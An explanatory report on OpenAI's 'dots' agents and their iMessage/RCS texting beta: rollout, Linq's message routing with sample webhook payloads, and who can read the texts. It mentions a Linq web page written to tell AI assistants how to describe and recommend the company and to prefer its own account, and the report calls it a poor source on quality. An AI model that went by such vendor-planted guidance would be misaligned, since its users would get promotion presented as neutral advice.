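# Texting a ChatGPT dot: OpenAI's personal agents on iMessage and RCS

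## What OpenAI announced and what a dot is

A dot is a personal AI agent inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant. "Agent" here means an AI system that can answer questions and also take actions with tools, such as a web browser or an email account. OpenAI launched dots on September 29, 2026. Each dot belongs to one ChatGPT account, whose holder is the dot's owner. Unlike an ordinary ChatGPT conversation, which waits for the next question, a dot works in the background and can message its owner without a new request.

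For the first month, owners could reach a dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, as Sood wrote in *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* (2026), but not through the app they use to text friends and family. OpenAI added that option on October 28, 2026.

### The texting beta

In the October 28 entry of its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI announced a beta for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive family of personal ChatGPT plans. An owner in the beta can text the dot through iMessage on an iPhone or RCS on an Android phone. The dot replies, and it also texts first with updates that OpenAI says "may be relevant for you". The dot can exchange texts only with its owner. OpenAI says the feature doesn't give the dot or the company access to the owner's other text conversations. Linq, an outside company, sends and receives the messages.

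To turn on texting, the owner checks that iMessage (on iPhone) or RCS (on Android) is on, then opens the dot's profile in ChatGPT and selects Texting. The owner must already have a dot, and at launch people could create one only in the ChatGPT desktop app or on the desktop website. Early owners set up their dots at a computer and got texting a month later.

People text the same dot they use in the app. OpenAI states that texting shares the app's memory and plugins, so context carries over. Someone who spent the morning planning a trip with a dot in the app should be able to text it later about the second hotel without explaining which trip.

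OpenAI's release note mentions neither photos nor voice notes, but the press reports do. Priyadarshini (2026), in *OpenAI now lets you text your ChatGPT Dot agent*, reports that subscribers can send photos and voice messages and assign tasks by text. Sood says the dot can send updates, photos and voice notes. These accounts are compatible, and both may well be right.

### iMessage, RCS and SMS

"Texting" can mean using any of several systems that often share one phone app. The oldest is SMS (Short Message Service), which sends only text, in pieces of up to 160 characters, over mobile operators' own networks. iMessage is Apple's internet messaging service, which the iPhone's Messages app uses when the recipient can receive it. RCS (Rich Communication Services) is the standard that succeeds SMS. It uses a data connection and adds photos, voice notes and typing indicators. Most Android users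 get it through Google Messages, often without noticing that a conversation has switched from SMS.

People texting a friend can mostly ignore these differences because the phone picks a system by itself. The differences matter a little more with a dot, because OpenAI's setup instructions cover iMessage and RCS but not SMS. An owner who has switched off both iMessage and RCS has no documented way to text a dot.

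### The parts of a dot

In September, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* described dots as "always-on agents built to handle everything". By December, OpenAI was calling them "proactive personal assistants that can take on ongoing responsibilities" in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The second phrase is friendlier and promises less, but the underlying description hasn't changed. The owner gives the dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and decides what it may do alone. The dot works towards the goal on its own computer and brings results back for review.

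At launch, the model that did a dot's reading, writing and deciding was GPT-6 Astra. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* points out that this was an existing model, and that OpenAI unveiled dots less than a day after delaying Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Most chats used a different model. When OpenAI updated the Chat tab in early October, it gave GPT-6 Sol to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, and GPT-6 Luna to users of the Free plan and of Go, the paid plan below Plus. Astra remained the model behind the "Pro" reasoning option. The release notes up to October 30 record new models for several parts of ChatGPT but no change of model for dots. Dots therefore ran on Astra at launch and for the month after, but it is not safe to assume that they still do in December.

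The second part is the cloud computer, a machine in a data center that the dot operates over the internet. OpenAI gives each dot its own, according to the company's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). The cloud computer lets the dot keep working when the owner shuts a laptop or loses phone signal. The dot can also use it to operate the websites of the many shops, landlords and clubs that offer no direct connection for software. Since December, a dot can sign in to some of these sites with the owner's permission, using logins the owner has saved in 1Password or in ChatGPT's own password manager.

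A new dot starts with context from ChatGPT memory, the information ChatGPT keeps about a person across conversations, and then learns how its owner likes to work, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, treats this as the main reason to pay for a dot when Meta has a free rival, because a person who already does much of their work in ChatGPT doesn't need to brief a separate app. This implies that a person who has told ChatGPT very little will find a new dot rather ordinary at first.

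Plugins are connections that let ChatGPT or a dot read from another service or act in it. Many can make changes as well as read. On October 27, the day before the texting beta, OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT for Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar, which let ChatGPT search a person's email, check their schedule, and change calendar events. Outside its own computer, a dot can see and act on only what its owner has connected. Within that limit, the owner's settings determine which steps the dot takes alone and which wait for approval. The owner can also pause the dot at any time.

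Dots overlap with two other parts of ChatGPT. ChatGPT Work is for longer jobs such as documents, spreadsheets and errands in a browser, and Codex is OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI suggests improving an app as a first project for a dot, which scopes the change, writes the code and tests it so that the owner has a working version to review. Codex does the same kind of task. oaoage's *dots* (2026), from a Japanese technology site, reports that tasks started in Codex or ChatGPT Work count against the subscriber's plan at the normal rate, whereas OpenAI has temporarily increased the usage that comes with dots. This implies that OpenAI accounts for those tasks separately, but it is weak evidence that a dot can start them by itself or that it passes its memory along when it does.

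A dot reports back through messages and a profile in ChatGPT. According to Keverenge, the owner can use the profile to see what the dot is working on, what it is monitoring in the background and what it has finished, and to remove tasks that no longer matter. In December OpenAI also began giving dots their own tab in the mobile app.

### One errand, step by step

One everyday use in OpenAI's December post involves a television that the owner bought a few weeks ago and that is now on sale for $300 less. The dot detects the price drop, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. OpenAI describes this errand in one sentence, but completing it requires every part described above, in roughly the following order.

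The dot first has to find out about the television, most likely from a receipt in the owner's email. This requires the owner to have connected an inbox through a plugin. (Keverenge, describing the same kind of errand, also starts from a connected inbox.) The receipt gives the store, the exact model, the price and the date of purchase. Next the dot needs today's price. The store probably has no plugin, so the dot opens the product page in the browser on its cloud computer, and it checks repeatedly because the sale may begin on any day. The owner's absence matters most at this step, because nobody is in a chat asking the dot to check.

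One day the price drops. A plain price alert would only send a notice, which would mildly annoy someone who had already bought the item. The model has to connect the lower price with the earlier purchase and a possible refund, which depends on the store's rules. So the dot opens the price-match policy and compares it with the receipt. It checks whether the purchase is recent enough and whether the policy covers a sale at the same store, and up to this point it has only read things.

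The dot would next ask the store for a refund in the owner's name, but OpenAI says it waits for approval first. It sends the owner a message explaining what it found and what it proposes to do. Owners in the texting beta may get this message as a text on their phone, while others see it in ChatGPT. If the owner agrees, the dot starts the refund request. The store may take days to answer, and the dot can keep the request open that long because it retains a computer and a memory of what it is waiting for.

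This is a favorable case because the gain is a round sum, the facts are on two web pages and a mistake would do little harm. Other examples in the same post require more judgment, such as watching for apartments that fit a budget and the owner's preferences, or rearranging volunteers' shifts when two commitments at an event conflict. A dot that interprets "quiet street" too strictly will leave out good apartments, and the owner may never learn which ones. Rearranging shifts also affects people other than the owner.

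### How a dot differs from a chat, a scheduled task and the 2025 agent

By the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT already offered several ways to get things done, and a dot partly resembles each of them. Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026) distinguishes a dot from a normal chat by its ability to keep working between conversations, use its own cloud computer and draw on connected apps. Connected apps are a weak distinction, because OpenAI made the iCloud plugins available on every ChatGPT plan, including the free one, so a chat can read an inbox too. The real difference is that a dot can keep working between conversations. Someone who asks an ordinary chat whether a television has become cheaper can get a good answer, but will have to ask again the next day for an update.

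Scheduled tasks, which ChatGPT carries out at set times, narrow the gap. Since August 25, 2026, some of them can also respond to events. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), Plus and Pro subscribers can have ChatGPT Work respond to a new Gmail message, a message in a Slack channel or a change to a GitHub pull request (a proposed edit to shared code). These tasks use webhooks, which are automatic signals that one service sends to another when something happens. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT summarizes an email announcing that registration has opened. A task pauses at any step that needs approval. Free users can have up to three active tasks, which recur at most once a day and can't use webhooks.

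For the registration email, a dot and a scheduled task would do much the same thing, and the scheduled task is simpler. To catch the television's price drop with a scheduled task, however, the owner would have to think of it in advance, write an instruction that names the product, the store and the condition, and do it again for the next purchase. The owner of a dot can give it a broader responsibility, such as saving money on the household's purchases, and the dot has to work out that a particular receipt is worth following. That is more useful when it goes well, but harder to predict, because nobody has specified in advance what will make the dot act.

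The closest ancestor of a dot is ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on July 17, 2025, and which also had its own computer. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025), a post OpenAI now marks as outdated, suggested requests such as planning and buying the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four, or analyzing three competitors and making a slide deck about them. The post also uses the word "proactively," but to describe how the agent chose among its tools after a person had given it a task, whereas a dot may begin a task that nobody requested.

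The usage limits for the two products reflect this. OpenAI limited agent mode to 40 messages a month on Plus and most Business and Enterprise plans, and 400 on Pro. A user's initial request counted toward the limit, as did each run of a scheduled task that called on the agent, but clarifying questions and sign-in steps did not. This system is sensible for a tool that people use now and then, but it fits a dot badly, because a dot may check the same store page for three weeks after a single request, or without being asked at all.

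### From DevDay to Plus

OpenAI introduced dots at DevDay, its developer conference, on September 29, 2026, as one of more than 20 announcements that day. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts ChatGPT's total weekly audience at 1.2 billion people. Very few of them could have a dot at first. The table below shows the stages in which OpenAI widened access.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | For whom |
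|---|---|---|
| September 29 | Dots launch, with a gradual rollout | Pro, except in the European Economic Area (EEA), the UK and Switzerland; Business Premium; Enterprise as a beta that is off by default |
| October 28 | Texting beta through iMessage and RCS | Pro in the United States |
| November | Test on the Plus plan | Selected Plus subscribers |
| November 18 | Dots become available by default, unless an administrator opts out | Eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces |
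| December 2 | Plus joins worldwide, and the regional exclusions end | Plus, Pro, Business Standard and Business Premium |

Business Standard, the cheaper kind of seat in a company's workspace, was not included at launch but had been added by December 2. A person with this seat can create one personal dot in the workspace, subject to usage limits. OpenAI's help pages refer to supported regions, so "worldwide" may not mean every country. On personal plans, OpenAI limits dots to people aged 18 and older. The December rollout is gradual, so some Plus subscribers will have had to wait for access after the announcement. Thesis9 reports that the Free and Go plans do not include dots.

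The largest change for individuals was the price. Until December, getting a dot on a personal account generally required Pro, which starts at $100 a month according to Keverenge. Pro also comes in $200 and $500 versions, and OpenAI introduced the $500 one on the same day as dots. Plus costs $20 a month and now includes a dot at no extra charge, so the lowest price for a dot on a personal account fell by four fifths in about nine weeks. The examples in OpenAI's December post suit the new audience. The post opens with an internet bill, a television and an apartment hunt, while the starter projects in OpenAI's help article are a presentation, a set of show notes with social media posts, and an app.

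It is less clear how much dot usage each plan includes. At launch OpenAI promised that for the next month a dot's usage would not count towards the allowances in Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and that terms for each plan would follow. That month ended at the end of October. On October 29 OpenAI doubled the ChatGPT Work and Codex allowance on the $100 and $500 Pro plans and canceled a planned cut to the same allowance on the $200 plan, but the release notes through October 30 contain no terms for dots. According to oaoage, as of December, Plus, Pro and Business plans include dots with temporarily increased usage, while Enterprise customers can use them free until January 13, 2027 and start paying on January 14. Because the increase is temporary, a subscriber who gives a dot a dozen standing errands this winter cannot yet tell how many of them the plan will cover later.

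The December expansion brought dots to the cheaper plan, but not texting. According to oaoage's summary of the December 2 changes, only eligible Pro users can exchange messages through iMessage and RCS. This is a single secondary source, but it fits OpenAI's October note, and nothing in Keverenge's coverage of the expansion contradicts it. oaoage doesn't specify whether "eligible" still means Pro users in the United States. October's note set that limit, and no later announcement is known to have lifted it, so the cautious reading is that it still applies. An American can therefore get a dot on the $20-a-month plan but needs a plan costing at least $100 a month to text with it.

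Owners on Plus can reach a dot through ChatGPT, Slack, voice calls and Apple CarPlay, which puts iPhone apps on a car's screen. OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses, so an owner could copy a dot into a scheduling thread and have it find a time that suits everyone. In the texting beta, by contrast, a dot can exchange messages only with its owner.

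## How a text travels between a phone and a dot

Suppose the owner of the television texts the dot, "Has the store answered?" The text goes from the phone's messaging app to Apple's servers or the RCS network, then to Linq, then to OpenAI's servers, where the dot's model processes it. The dot's reply returns along the same route. On the phone, the exchange looks like any other text conversation.

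OpenAI has confirmed little about the route beyond Linq's part in it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, the index of the company's help articles, listed two articles about dots in mid-November but none with texting in its title. (It also listed a guide to 1-800-ChatGPT, a service for calling or messaging ChatGPT itself, which is easy to confuse with this one.)

Most of the remaining steps can be worked out from Linq's detailed instructions for developers and from what Apple and Google have published about parts of their own networks. But Linq's instructions cover what any customer can do, so parts of OpenAI's own setup have to be inferred, and other parts are unknown.

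### From the phone to Linq

When someone turns on iMessage, their phone registers with Apple. Apple's identity service keeps a directory of the addresses where each person can receive iMessages, usually a phone number and often an email address too, and the devices linked to each address. Each device creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key and gives Apple the public one.

When the owner presses send, the phone looks up the recipient's address in this directory and gets back a list of devices and their public keys. It encrypts a copy of the message for each device and sends the copies through Apple's servers. Replies work the same way, so a dot's reply can appear on the owner's iPhone and Mac at once. Apple's servers also hold messages for offline devices. For its business messaging service, which uses the same servers as iMessage, Apple says messages expire after 30 days.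 An owner who returns from two weeks without signal should still get the dot's texts.

The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, publishes the RCS standard, while the servers belong to the operators or to Google, which runs them for many operators. Before an RCS message goes out, the sender's side runs a capability check, which queries the network to find out whether the recipient can receive RCS and which features will work. If the recipient can't receive RCS, the messaging app normally falls back to SMS. Google's *Capability checks* describes the same step for businesses. The business's software submits a phone number, and if that phone can't receive RCS, the business can use SMS or MMS, the extension of SMS that carries pictures.

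These steps are the same for any iMessage or RCS conversation, and there is no sign that Apple or the operators handle a dot's texts differently. But both systems need a recipient, and because a dot has no phone, Linq supplies the recipient.

### What Linq does with the text

A messaging provider gives other companies phone numbers, which Linq calls lines, and the software to use them. OpenAI could build its own system for SMS and RCS by making arrangements with operators. iMessage is harder because Apple offers no public API (application programming interface) for it, according to Linq's *Build AI Agents in iMessage*. An API is a set of commands that one company's software can send to another's. Linq sells its own API for iMessage, RCS and SMS.

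The API handles texts that a customer wants to send. For texts coming in, Linq uses webhooks, the same kind of automatic signal that can start a scheduled task in ChatGPT when an email arrives. The customer gives Linq an internet address, and Linq sends a short structured notice there whenever something happens on one of the customer's lines. Linq's *Webhook Events* includes a sample notice for an incoming text. Cut down to the essentials, it looks like this:

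```
{
  "event_type": "message.received",
  "event_id": "2915e81c-...",
  "data": {
    "sender_handle": { "handle": "+12025559876" },
    "chat": {
      "id": "8f392755-...",
      "owner_handle": { "handle": "+12025551234" }
    },
    "parts": [ { "type": "text", "value": "Hello!" } ],
    "service": "iMessage"
  }
}
```

The first phone number belongs to the person who sent the text, and the second belongs to the line that received it. "Owner" here means the holder of the line, which is OpenAI or Linq, not the owner of a dot. The message is under "parts", in readable form, and the last field gives the service that carried it. On iMessage, the full version also identifies the sender's device and indicates whether the sender has used that device with this line before.

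It is much less clear how Linq gets a text out of Apple's network. Linq describes its service only as running "over real Apple infrastructure". Only a device registered with Apple can open an iMessage sent to an ordinary phone number, so Linq must be using something that Apple's network accepts as a device. In its *AI context* (2026), Linq criticizes setups in which teams run iMessage on their own Macs, which it calls "blue-bubble farms", as unreliable at scale, but it doesn't describe what it uses instead. The same page calls Linq the market's first "official provider", which is strange because Linq's own website states that Apple has no official iMessage API. The phrase may refer to Apple's separate service for businesses, which does have approved providers.

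### What happens at OpenAI

OpenAI hasn't published an account of the next step, but Linq's notice shows what OpenAI's software has to do.

OpenAI must first work out whose dot the text is for. The notice contains a phone number but no ChatGPT account, so OpenAI needs a record that connects the two. It would most naturally create that record when the owner selects Texting in the dot's profile. OpenAI hasn't said whether every dot gets its own number. Thousands of owners could text the same number and still reach their own dots, because a single line can hold a separate conversation with each person who texts it.

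The software should also discard duplicates. Webhook systems often resend a notice when they get no confirmation that it arrived, and Linq gives each event a unique ID so that customers can recognize repeats. Duplicates are a bigger problem for an agent than for a chatbot, which would just answer twice. An agent that receives "order another box" twice might order two boxes.

When an owner texts "book Thursday" and then edits it to "book Friday", Linq can report the edit as a second event if the customer uses the newer version of Linq's event format. By then the dot may already be looking for a table on Thursday. A thumbs-up on a message also arrives as a separate event, with the reaction type "like" and the ID of the message it belongs to. OpenAI hasn't said whether it passes reactions on to the dot or whether a dot would take a thumbs-up as a yes.

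Once the text arrives, the dot does the same work as it would in the app. To answer the question about the television, it might search the connected inbox for an email from the store, or open the store's website on its cloud computer to look up the request. That could take a few seconds or much longer. On iMessage, Linq's customers can show a typing indicator, so the owner would at least know that the text had arrived. Linq doesn't offer this on RCS, although the RCS standard supports it, so an Android owner may have to wait without that sign.

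### The reply

To answer, OpenAI's software sends Linq a request through the API. Linq's *Protocol Selection* has a sample, shown here with the phone numbers changed to match the incoming text above:

```
{
  "from": "+12025551234",
  "to": ["+12025559876"],
  "message": {
    "preferred_service": "iMessage",
    "parts": [
      { "type": "text", "value": "Sent via iMessage only" }
    ]
  }
}
```

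Linq's sample starts a new chat. In an existing conversation, the software would more likely use the chat ID from the incoming notice, but the basic information would still be the sending line, the recipient, the content and, optionally, the service. Linq then passes the message to Apple's servers or the RCS network, and the owner's phone receives it like any other text.

Linq notifies the customer when the message leaves the line, when it reaches the owner's device, and, if the owner's phone shares read receipts, when the owner reads it. If sending fails, Linq reports an error and a reason, such as a timeout. OpenAI can therefore usually distinguish a text that never arrived from one that the owner saw and ignored. OpenAI hasn't said whether dots use this information, though it would be useful to an agent that needs an answer before it can continue an errand.

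A proactive message uses only this return half of the route. When the dot detects the price drop, OpenAI's software makes the request without an incoming text.

### A registered business or an ordinary number

A company can appear in the iPhone's Messages app in two ways, which have different rules. It can register for Apple Messages for Business, Apple's official channel for companies, or it can use what looks like an ordinary phone number with iMessage turned on. Linq sells both. The table below combines the comparison in Linq's *Apple Messages* with Apple's description of what a business learns about the person texting it.

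| | Ordinary-looking number | Registered business account |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A phone line | One registered business |
| Who can write first | Either side | The customer, unless the business sends an invitation |
| Size of a chat | Groups of up to 31 addresses | One customer and the business |
| What the company gets | The sender's phone number or other address | An ID that is different for every business |
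| Confirmation | Delivery and read receipts | Only that the system accepted the message |
| Opting out | Keywords such as STOP | A built-in record of consent |

A registered business has no phone number in this system. Linq's *Channels* explains that the customer opens the conversation through a link containing the business's ID. In an older guide, Apple says the provider receives customers' messages, routes them and forwards them to the business, which is much the same job Linq has in the texting beta. Apple adds that the business does not receive the customer's phone number, email address or iCloud details.

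OpenAI hasn't said which of these methods dots use, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. An ordinary-looking number seems more likely because OpenAI refers to "iMessage", which is Linq's name for its phone-line service. Linq calls the business service "Apple Messages". The phone-line API also covers RCS, so OpenAI could serve iPhones and Android phones through one connection. A business account would need a second API with separate credentials, just for iPhones.

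There is also a reasonable case that dots use a business account. A dot can exchange texts only with its owner, so a channel limited to one-to-one chats would suit it well. Proactive messages don't rule out a business account either, because the restriction is on who writes first. An owner could send an opening text during setup, and the dot could send updates from then on. OpenAI is also large and closely watched, which gives it an obvious reason to prefer the channel that Apple officially supports.

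An ordinary-looking number seems more likely than a business account, mainly because of the single API, but this is a guess, and OpenAI could change the design during the beta. Owners can check the top of the conversation, which would show a phone number if the dot is using a line and the name of a business if it is using a business account.

Android has a similar division. To use Google's capability check, a business must supply the ID of its registered sender, which Google calls an "agent" (unrelated to AI agents). Linq's instructions use phone lines for both RCS and iMessage, but they don't establish how a dot is identified as the sender of an RCS message.

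### Photos and voice notes

Linq's list of features includes the photos and voice notes that Priyadarshini and Sood report, with some differences between services:

| Feature | iMessage | RCS | SMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and video | Yes | Yes | Through MMS |
| Voice notes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other files | Up to 100 MB | Limited | No |
| Delivery and read receipts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Typing indicator | Yes | No | No |
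| Reactions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replies attached to one message | Yes | No | No |

The last row is slightly uncertain, because further down the same page Linq lists threading among the reasons to choose RCS. If the table is right, an iPhone owner can attach "yes" to a particular question from the dot, and the notice to OpenAI can include which question it was. An Android owner with two unanswered questions would need to write a longer reply to show which one they were answering.

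In Linq's samples, the notice it sends its customer about a message with a file contains the file's name, type and size, and a link to a copy on Linq's servers instead of the file itself. These samples show outgoing messages, but Linq states that notices of incoming texts include attachments too, so they probably work the same way. If an owner photographs the label on a broken dishwasher and asks for a replacement part, the picture would go to Linq, OpenAI's software would download it from the link, and the dot would then read the model number.

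A voice note is an audio file and would take the same path, but OpenAI hasn't explained what happens to it afterwards. The dot's model might process the sound directly, or another system might turn it into text first. OpenAI already offers transcription. On October 6, three weeks before the texting beta, it let paying ChatGPT subscribers upload recordings and get transcripts, warning that these may contain mistakes and that quality varies between languages. Such mistakes could matter more with a dot, because it might act on "fifteen" where a person reading the transcript could spot that it should have been "fifty".

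### When iMessage or RCS is off

Linq advertises automatic fallback to SMS, but each customer can choose whether to use it. The feature is therefore consistent with OpenAI telling owners that they need to turn on iMessage or RCS to use the beta.

If a customer doesn't choose a service, Linq tries iMessage first, then RCS, then SMS. Under this default, an owner who turned off iMessage would still receive the dot's texts in a plainer form. Recent iPhones support RCS, so the texts might not fall back to SMS. If they did, voice notes would stop working, and OpenAI would no longer receive confirmation that a text had arrived.

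A customer can also require iMessage, in which case the message fails if the recipient can't receive it that way. Linq has no equivalent setting for RCS, so a customer that asks for RCS gets SMS whenever RCS is unavailable. If OpenAI wants to keep dots off SMS, it can use the iMessage setting on iPhones, but on Android it has to check before sending. According to Linq's *Capability*, the result of that check can include the service that would carry a message to that person at that moment. OpenAI's software could hold the message if the result was SMS.

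It would have to repeat the check often. Linq's *Capability Checks* says the result depends on the person's device and account as well as the phone number, and changes when someone moves from an iPhone to Android or turns iMessage off. Linq advises customers to store a result for minutes rather than days. A dot may have nothing to report for three weeks, so a successful check on the day the owner set up texting would be weak evidence that the next text will get through.

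OpenAI hasn't said which approach it takes, or what happens if an owner's phone sends a text as SMS, which some phones do automatically when iMessage is unavailable. Linq's lines can handle SMS, so the text might reach OpenAI, and OpenAI's software might accept or ignore it. Either way, the owner could still reach the dot in the ChatGPT app, since turning off iMessage affects only the route to the phone.

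### Starting in the app and continuing by text

Linq's notice for an incoming text contains the new message, the phone numbers, the chat ID and some technical details, but no earlier messages. If an owner texts "is the second one still free?", nothing in the notice shows that they mean a hotel from that morning's trip planning.

The missing information has to come from OpenAI's side, through the memory and plugins that texting shares with the app. OpenAI's software matches the text to the owner's dot, which draws on information it already has, such as the list of hotels from the morning, the dates, and perhaps a preference for quiet rooms that it learned months ago. If the owner has connected a calendar, the dot can check that too. The phone doesn't need to store or send any of this. A task can also move from text to the app, so an owner might text a new budget and find that the dot has applied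 it when they next open the app.

Sood says the feature is useful mainly because of this continuity, and that seems right. Without it, the owner would have to brief a second assistant by typing on a phone.

OpenAI's promise that "context carries over" could mean that the dot has every word of the earlier conversation or only the parts it saved as memory. The difference is slight for most errands, but it would matter if the owner asked for something exact, such as the third sentence of a draft from the previous week. OpenAI hasn't said whether texts appear as a readable conversation in the ChatGPT app or only influence what the dot remembers.

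Since October 30, OpenAI has been rolling out a way to stay signed in to two ChatGPT accounts in its mobile apps. Each account has its own memory, and a dot belongs to only one account, so someone who plans a trip in a work account and then texts the dot linked to their personal account will probably have to explain the trip again.

### Linq's history and figures

Elliott Potter and Pat Sully founded Linq, which used to sell digital business cards for sharing contact details by phone. It has since moved to messaging software for AI agents, and it raised $20 million in 2026 to expand that business. Linq says on its website that it is not a business card company, but the shopping cart on the same page still offers a digital card for $14.99.

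Linq wrote that page to tell AI assistants how to describe the company, when to recommend it, and that they should prefer its account to those of third parties. The page is a reasonable source for what Linq sells and who founded it, but a poor one for how good the service is.

The performance figures need the same care, because they all come from Linq. The company reports that it has processed more than 150 million messages for over 1,000 teams, that its service is available 99.95% of the time and that its latency, or delay, is under 120 milliseconds. Linq includes the availability figure in its customer contracts, so it has some reason to meet it, but that figure still allows about 22 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. In one place Linq describes the delay as a median, so half of messages could take longer, and it doesn't specify which part of the journey it measures. Someone texting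 a dot would hardly notice a tenth of a second anyway, because the dot will usually spend far longer reading and searching.

Linq's pricing may matter more to OpenAI than its speed. Linq usually charges a flat monthly fee, with no charge per message. On those terms, the updates a dot sends, including ones its owner never asked for, would add nothing to OpenAI's messaging bill. Linq doesn't publish its rates, however, and the terms of its deal with OpenAI are not public.

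## Who can read the messages

Sood reports OpenAI as saying that a texting conversation is strictly between the owner and the dot. OpenAI's own wording, that the two can text only each other, is narrower. It restricts who can take part in the conversation, but does not rule out that a service carrying the messages could read them.

Outsiders probably can't read a text while it travels between an iPhone and Linq, but Android owners have less assurance of this. Once the text arrives, Linq and OpenAI can both read it. They can't see the owner's other conversations unless the owner shares something from them.

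### On the way

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices at the two ends of a conversation can decrypt the messages. Each device stores its own private key and doesn't share it, so any company that carries the messages between them can't read them.

Companies also advertise two weaker kinds of encryption, and a service that uses both may still be able to read everything its customers send. Encryption in transit protects a message as it travels between machines, but each machine that receives the message decrypts it. Encryption at rest protects stored data from someone who steals a disk, for example, but the company running the server can usually still read the data.

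Apple's *iMessage security overview* says that all iMessage content and attachments are end-to-end encrypted and that Apple doesn't store them. (Its servers do hold copies for offline devices, but Apple can't open them.) Whether this protection covers texts to a dot depends on how the dot connects to iMessage, which is unsettled. If dots use an ordinary-looking number, it should cover a text from the owner's iPhone to whatever Linq has registered with Apple as a device. If they use a registered business account, it may not, because Linq says Apple Messages for Business lacks end-to-end encryption.

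In *iOS 26.5 brings E2EE for RCS*, Alex Sinclair announced on behalf of the GSMA that end-to-end encryption for RCS was starting to roll out between iPhones running iOS 26.5 and Android phones running the latest Google Messages. The announcement covers texts between two people's phones, but it doesn't establish that the same encryption works with a business sender or a line operated by a messaging provider. Without that evidence, an Android owner should assume that the companies running the RCS servers could read a text to a dot.

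Even the strongest encryption covers only the contents of messages. Techlore points out that with encrypted RCS, the companies carrying a message can still see metadata, such as who texted whom, when, how often, and how large the attachments were. For a dot, the metadata would mainly show that someone has one and how much they use it. That is less revealing than a list of the people they text, though the timing of messages, such as a burst at 3 a.m., can still suggest something about the person.

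### On arrival

The case that companies can read these texts is short:

1. End-to-end encryption protects a message from everyone except the two ends.
2. When an owner texts a dot, companies run the far end.
3. Whoever runs an end can read what arrives there.
4. So those companies can read the owner's texts.

The first premise comes from the definition. The second follows from the route a text takes, since Linq receives it before OpenAI does. Linq's own sample notice contains the text in readable form, so its ordinary service is not just forwarding an encrypted message that only OpenAI can open.

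The third premise is true of ordinary servers, but a company can also run a model inside specialized hardware meant to keep even the company from inspecting the data. If dots worked this way, OpenAI could answer a text without having general access to it. But OpenAI says the infrastructure behind its products uses encryption in transit and at rest, the two weaker kinds, along with strict access controls. That description doesn't mention any such hardware, so the conclusion stands.

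"Can read" here means that a company is technically able to read messages, not that its employees routinely do. Software handles nearly all of the messages, and both companies limit what their staff may do. But a company can change those limits, break them by mistake or receive a court order. End-to-end encryption appeals to people because it doesn't depend on the good behavior of the company in the middle.

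The dot's texts can reveal private information to Linq, just as the owner's can. For example, a dot with a connected inbox might text, "The clinic moved your appointment to Thursday." Linq has no access to the inbox, but it receives this message, which the owner didn't write and may not have expected to share with a messaging company. Linq would not receive the update if the owner read it in the ChatGPT app instead.

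### Linq's claims about encryption

Linq's *For AI assistants* (2026), its marketing page for chatbots, lists end-to-end encryption as a feature of the company's iMessage API. It also says that all user data is encrypted and "inaccessible even to Linq".

The feature claim can be true of one part of the route. When Linq receives an iMessage on an ordinary number, Apple's encryption protects the message between the owner's phone and Linq's end, as it does for any other iMessage user. The encryption stops there, so the claim can't mean that only the owner and the dot can read the conversation.

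The claim that the data is inaccessible is much harder to defend. Linq says in its *Privacy Policy* (2026) that it obtains, processes and stores message content, media, call audio and transcripts. Customers can turn on features that use AI to transcribe calls or derive insights from this content, which would be difficult if Linq's software couldn't open it. Linq's *API Reference* includes a command for retrieving an old message and describes the protection as TLS in transit and AES-256 at rest. TLS is the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. AES-256 is a strong cipher, but Linq applies it on the server side, so Linq's own systems encrypt and decrypt the data.

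A more generous reading is that Linq's staff can't open customers' messages in the normal course of their work. Linq has a SOC 2 Type II certification, so an outside auditor has examined whether its security controls worked over a period of time. Good controls could well keep a curious employee away from the messages, but they don't determine who holds the encryption keys. Linq updated the privacy policy in June 2026 and the marketing page in August, so it could have improved its system in between, but a service that delivers readable text to its customers has little room for such an improvement.

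### What Linq keeps

Linq's privacy policy sets no fixed period for keeping messages. The company keeps information for as long as it reasonably needs it, which could be a week or several years. Its API reference is more specific and offers customers a choice:

| | Standard | Ephemeral, on request |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a message | Kept under Linq's general retention policy | Unavailable through the API after 60 minutes to 24 hours, as agreed with the customer |
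| Photos and other files | Kept until the customer deletes them | Removed about 24 to 48 hours after upload |
| Phone numbers, times and delivery status | Kept | Kept, with no limit tied to the message's expiry |

A customer has to request the ephemeral settings for messages and for files separately, so it could have only one of them. Data that is "unavailable through the API" may also remain in backups, which expire on their own schedule. Linq recommends these settings for health information, financial documents and identity checks. People will eventually send a personal assistant all three, so the choice of settings matters for dots. OpenAI's choice is not public, and OpenAI may have negotiated stricter terms than either option, as Linq's policy allows.

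Linq's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), its standard contract terms for handling personal data, lets the customer decide how Linq may use the data. Linq promises not to sell the data, to delete it promptly when the customer asks, and to start purging it when the contract ends. It must also notify the customer after a security breach. If OpenAI's contract follows this pattern, owners would learn about a breach at Linq when OpenAI told them.

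Linq has no single command that deletes all of a customer's files, so OpenAI's software would have to find and delete each photo an owner had sent. The programming is routine, but OpenAI would need to have done it.

### What OpenAI keeps

The summary of OpenAI's help center article *Dots privacy, security, and safety FAQs* lists what a dot can access, how it uses and protects information, and when it needs approval. Owners can check the article for current rules specific to dots. The general rules are in OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated May 18, more than four months before dots launched. Only Pro subscribers can text a dot, and they have personal accounts, so the consumer rules should apply to them rather than the separate terms for businesses.

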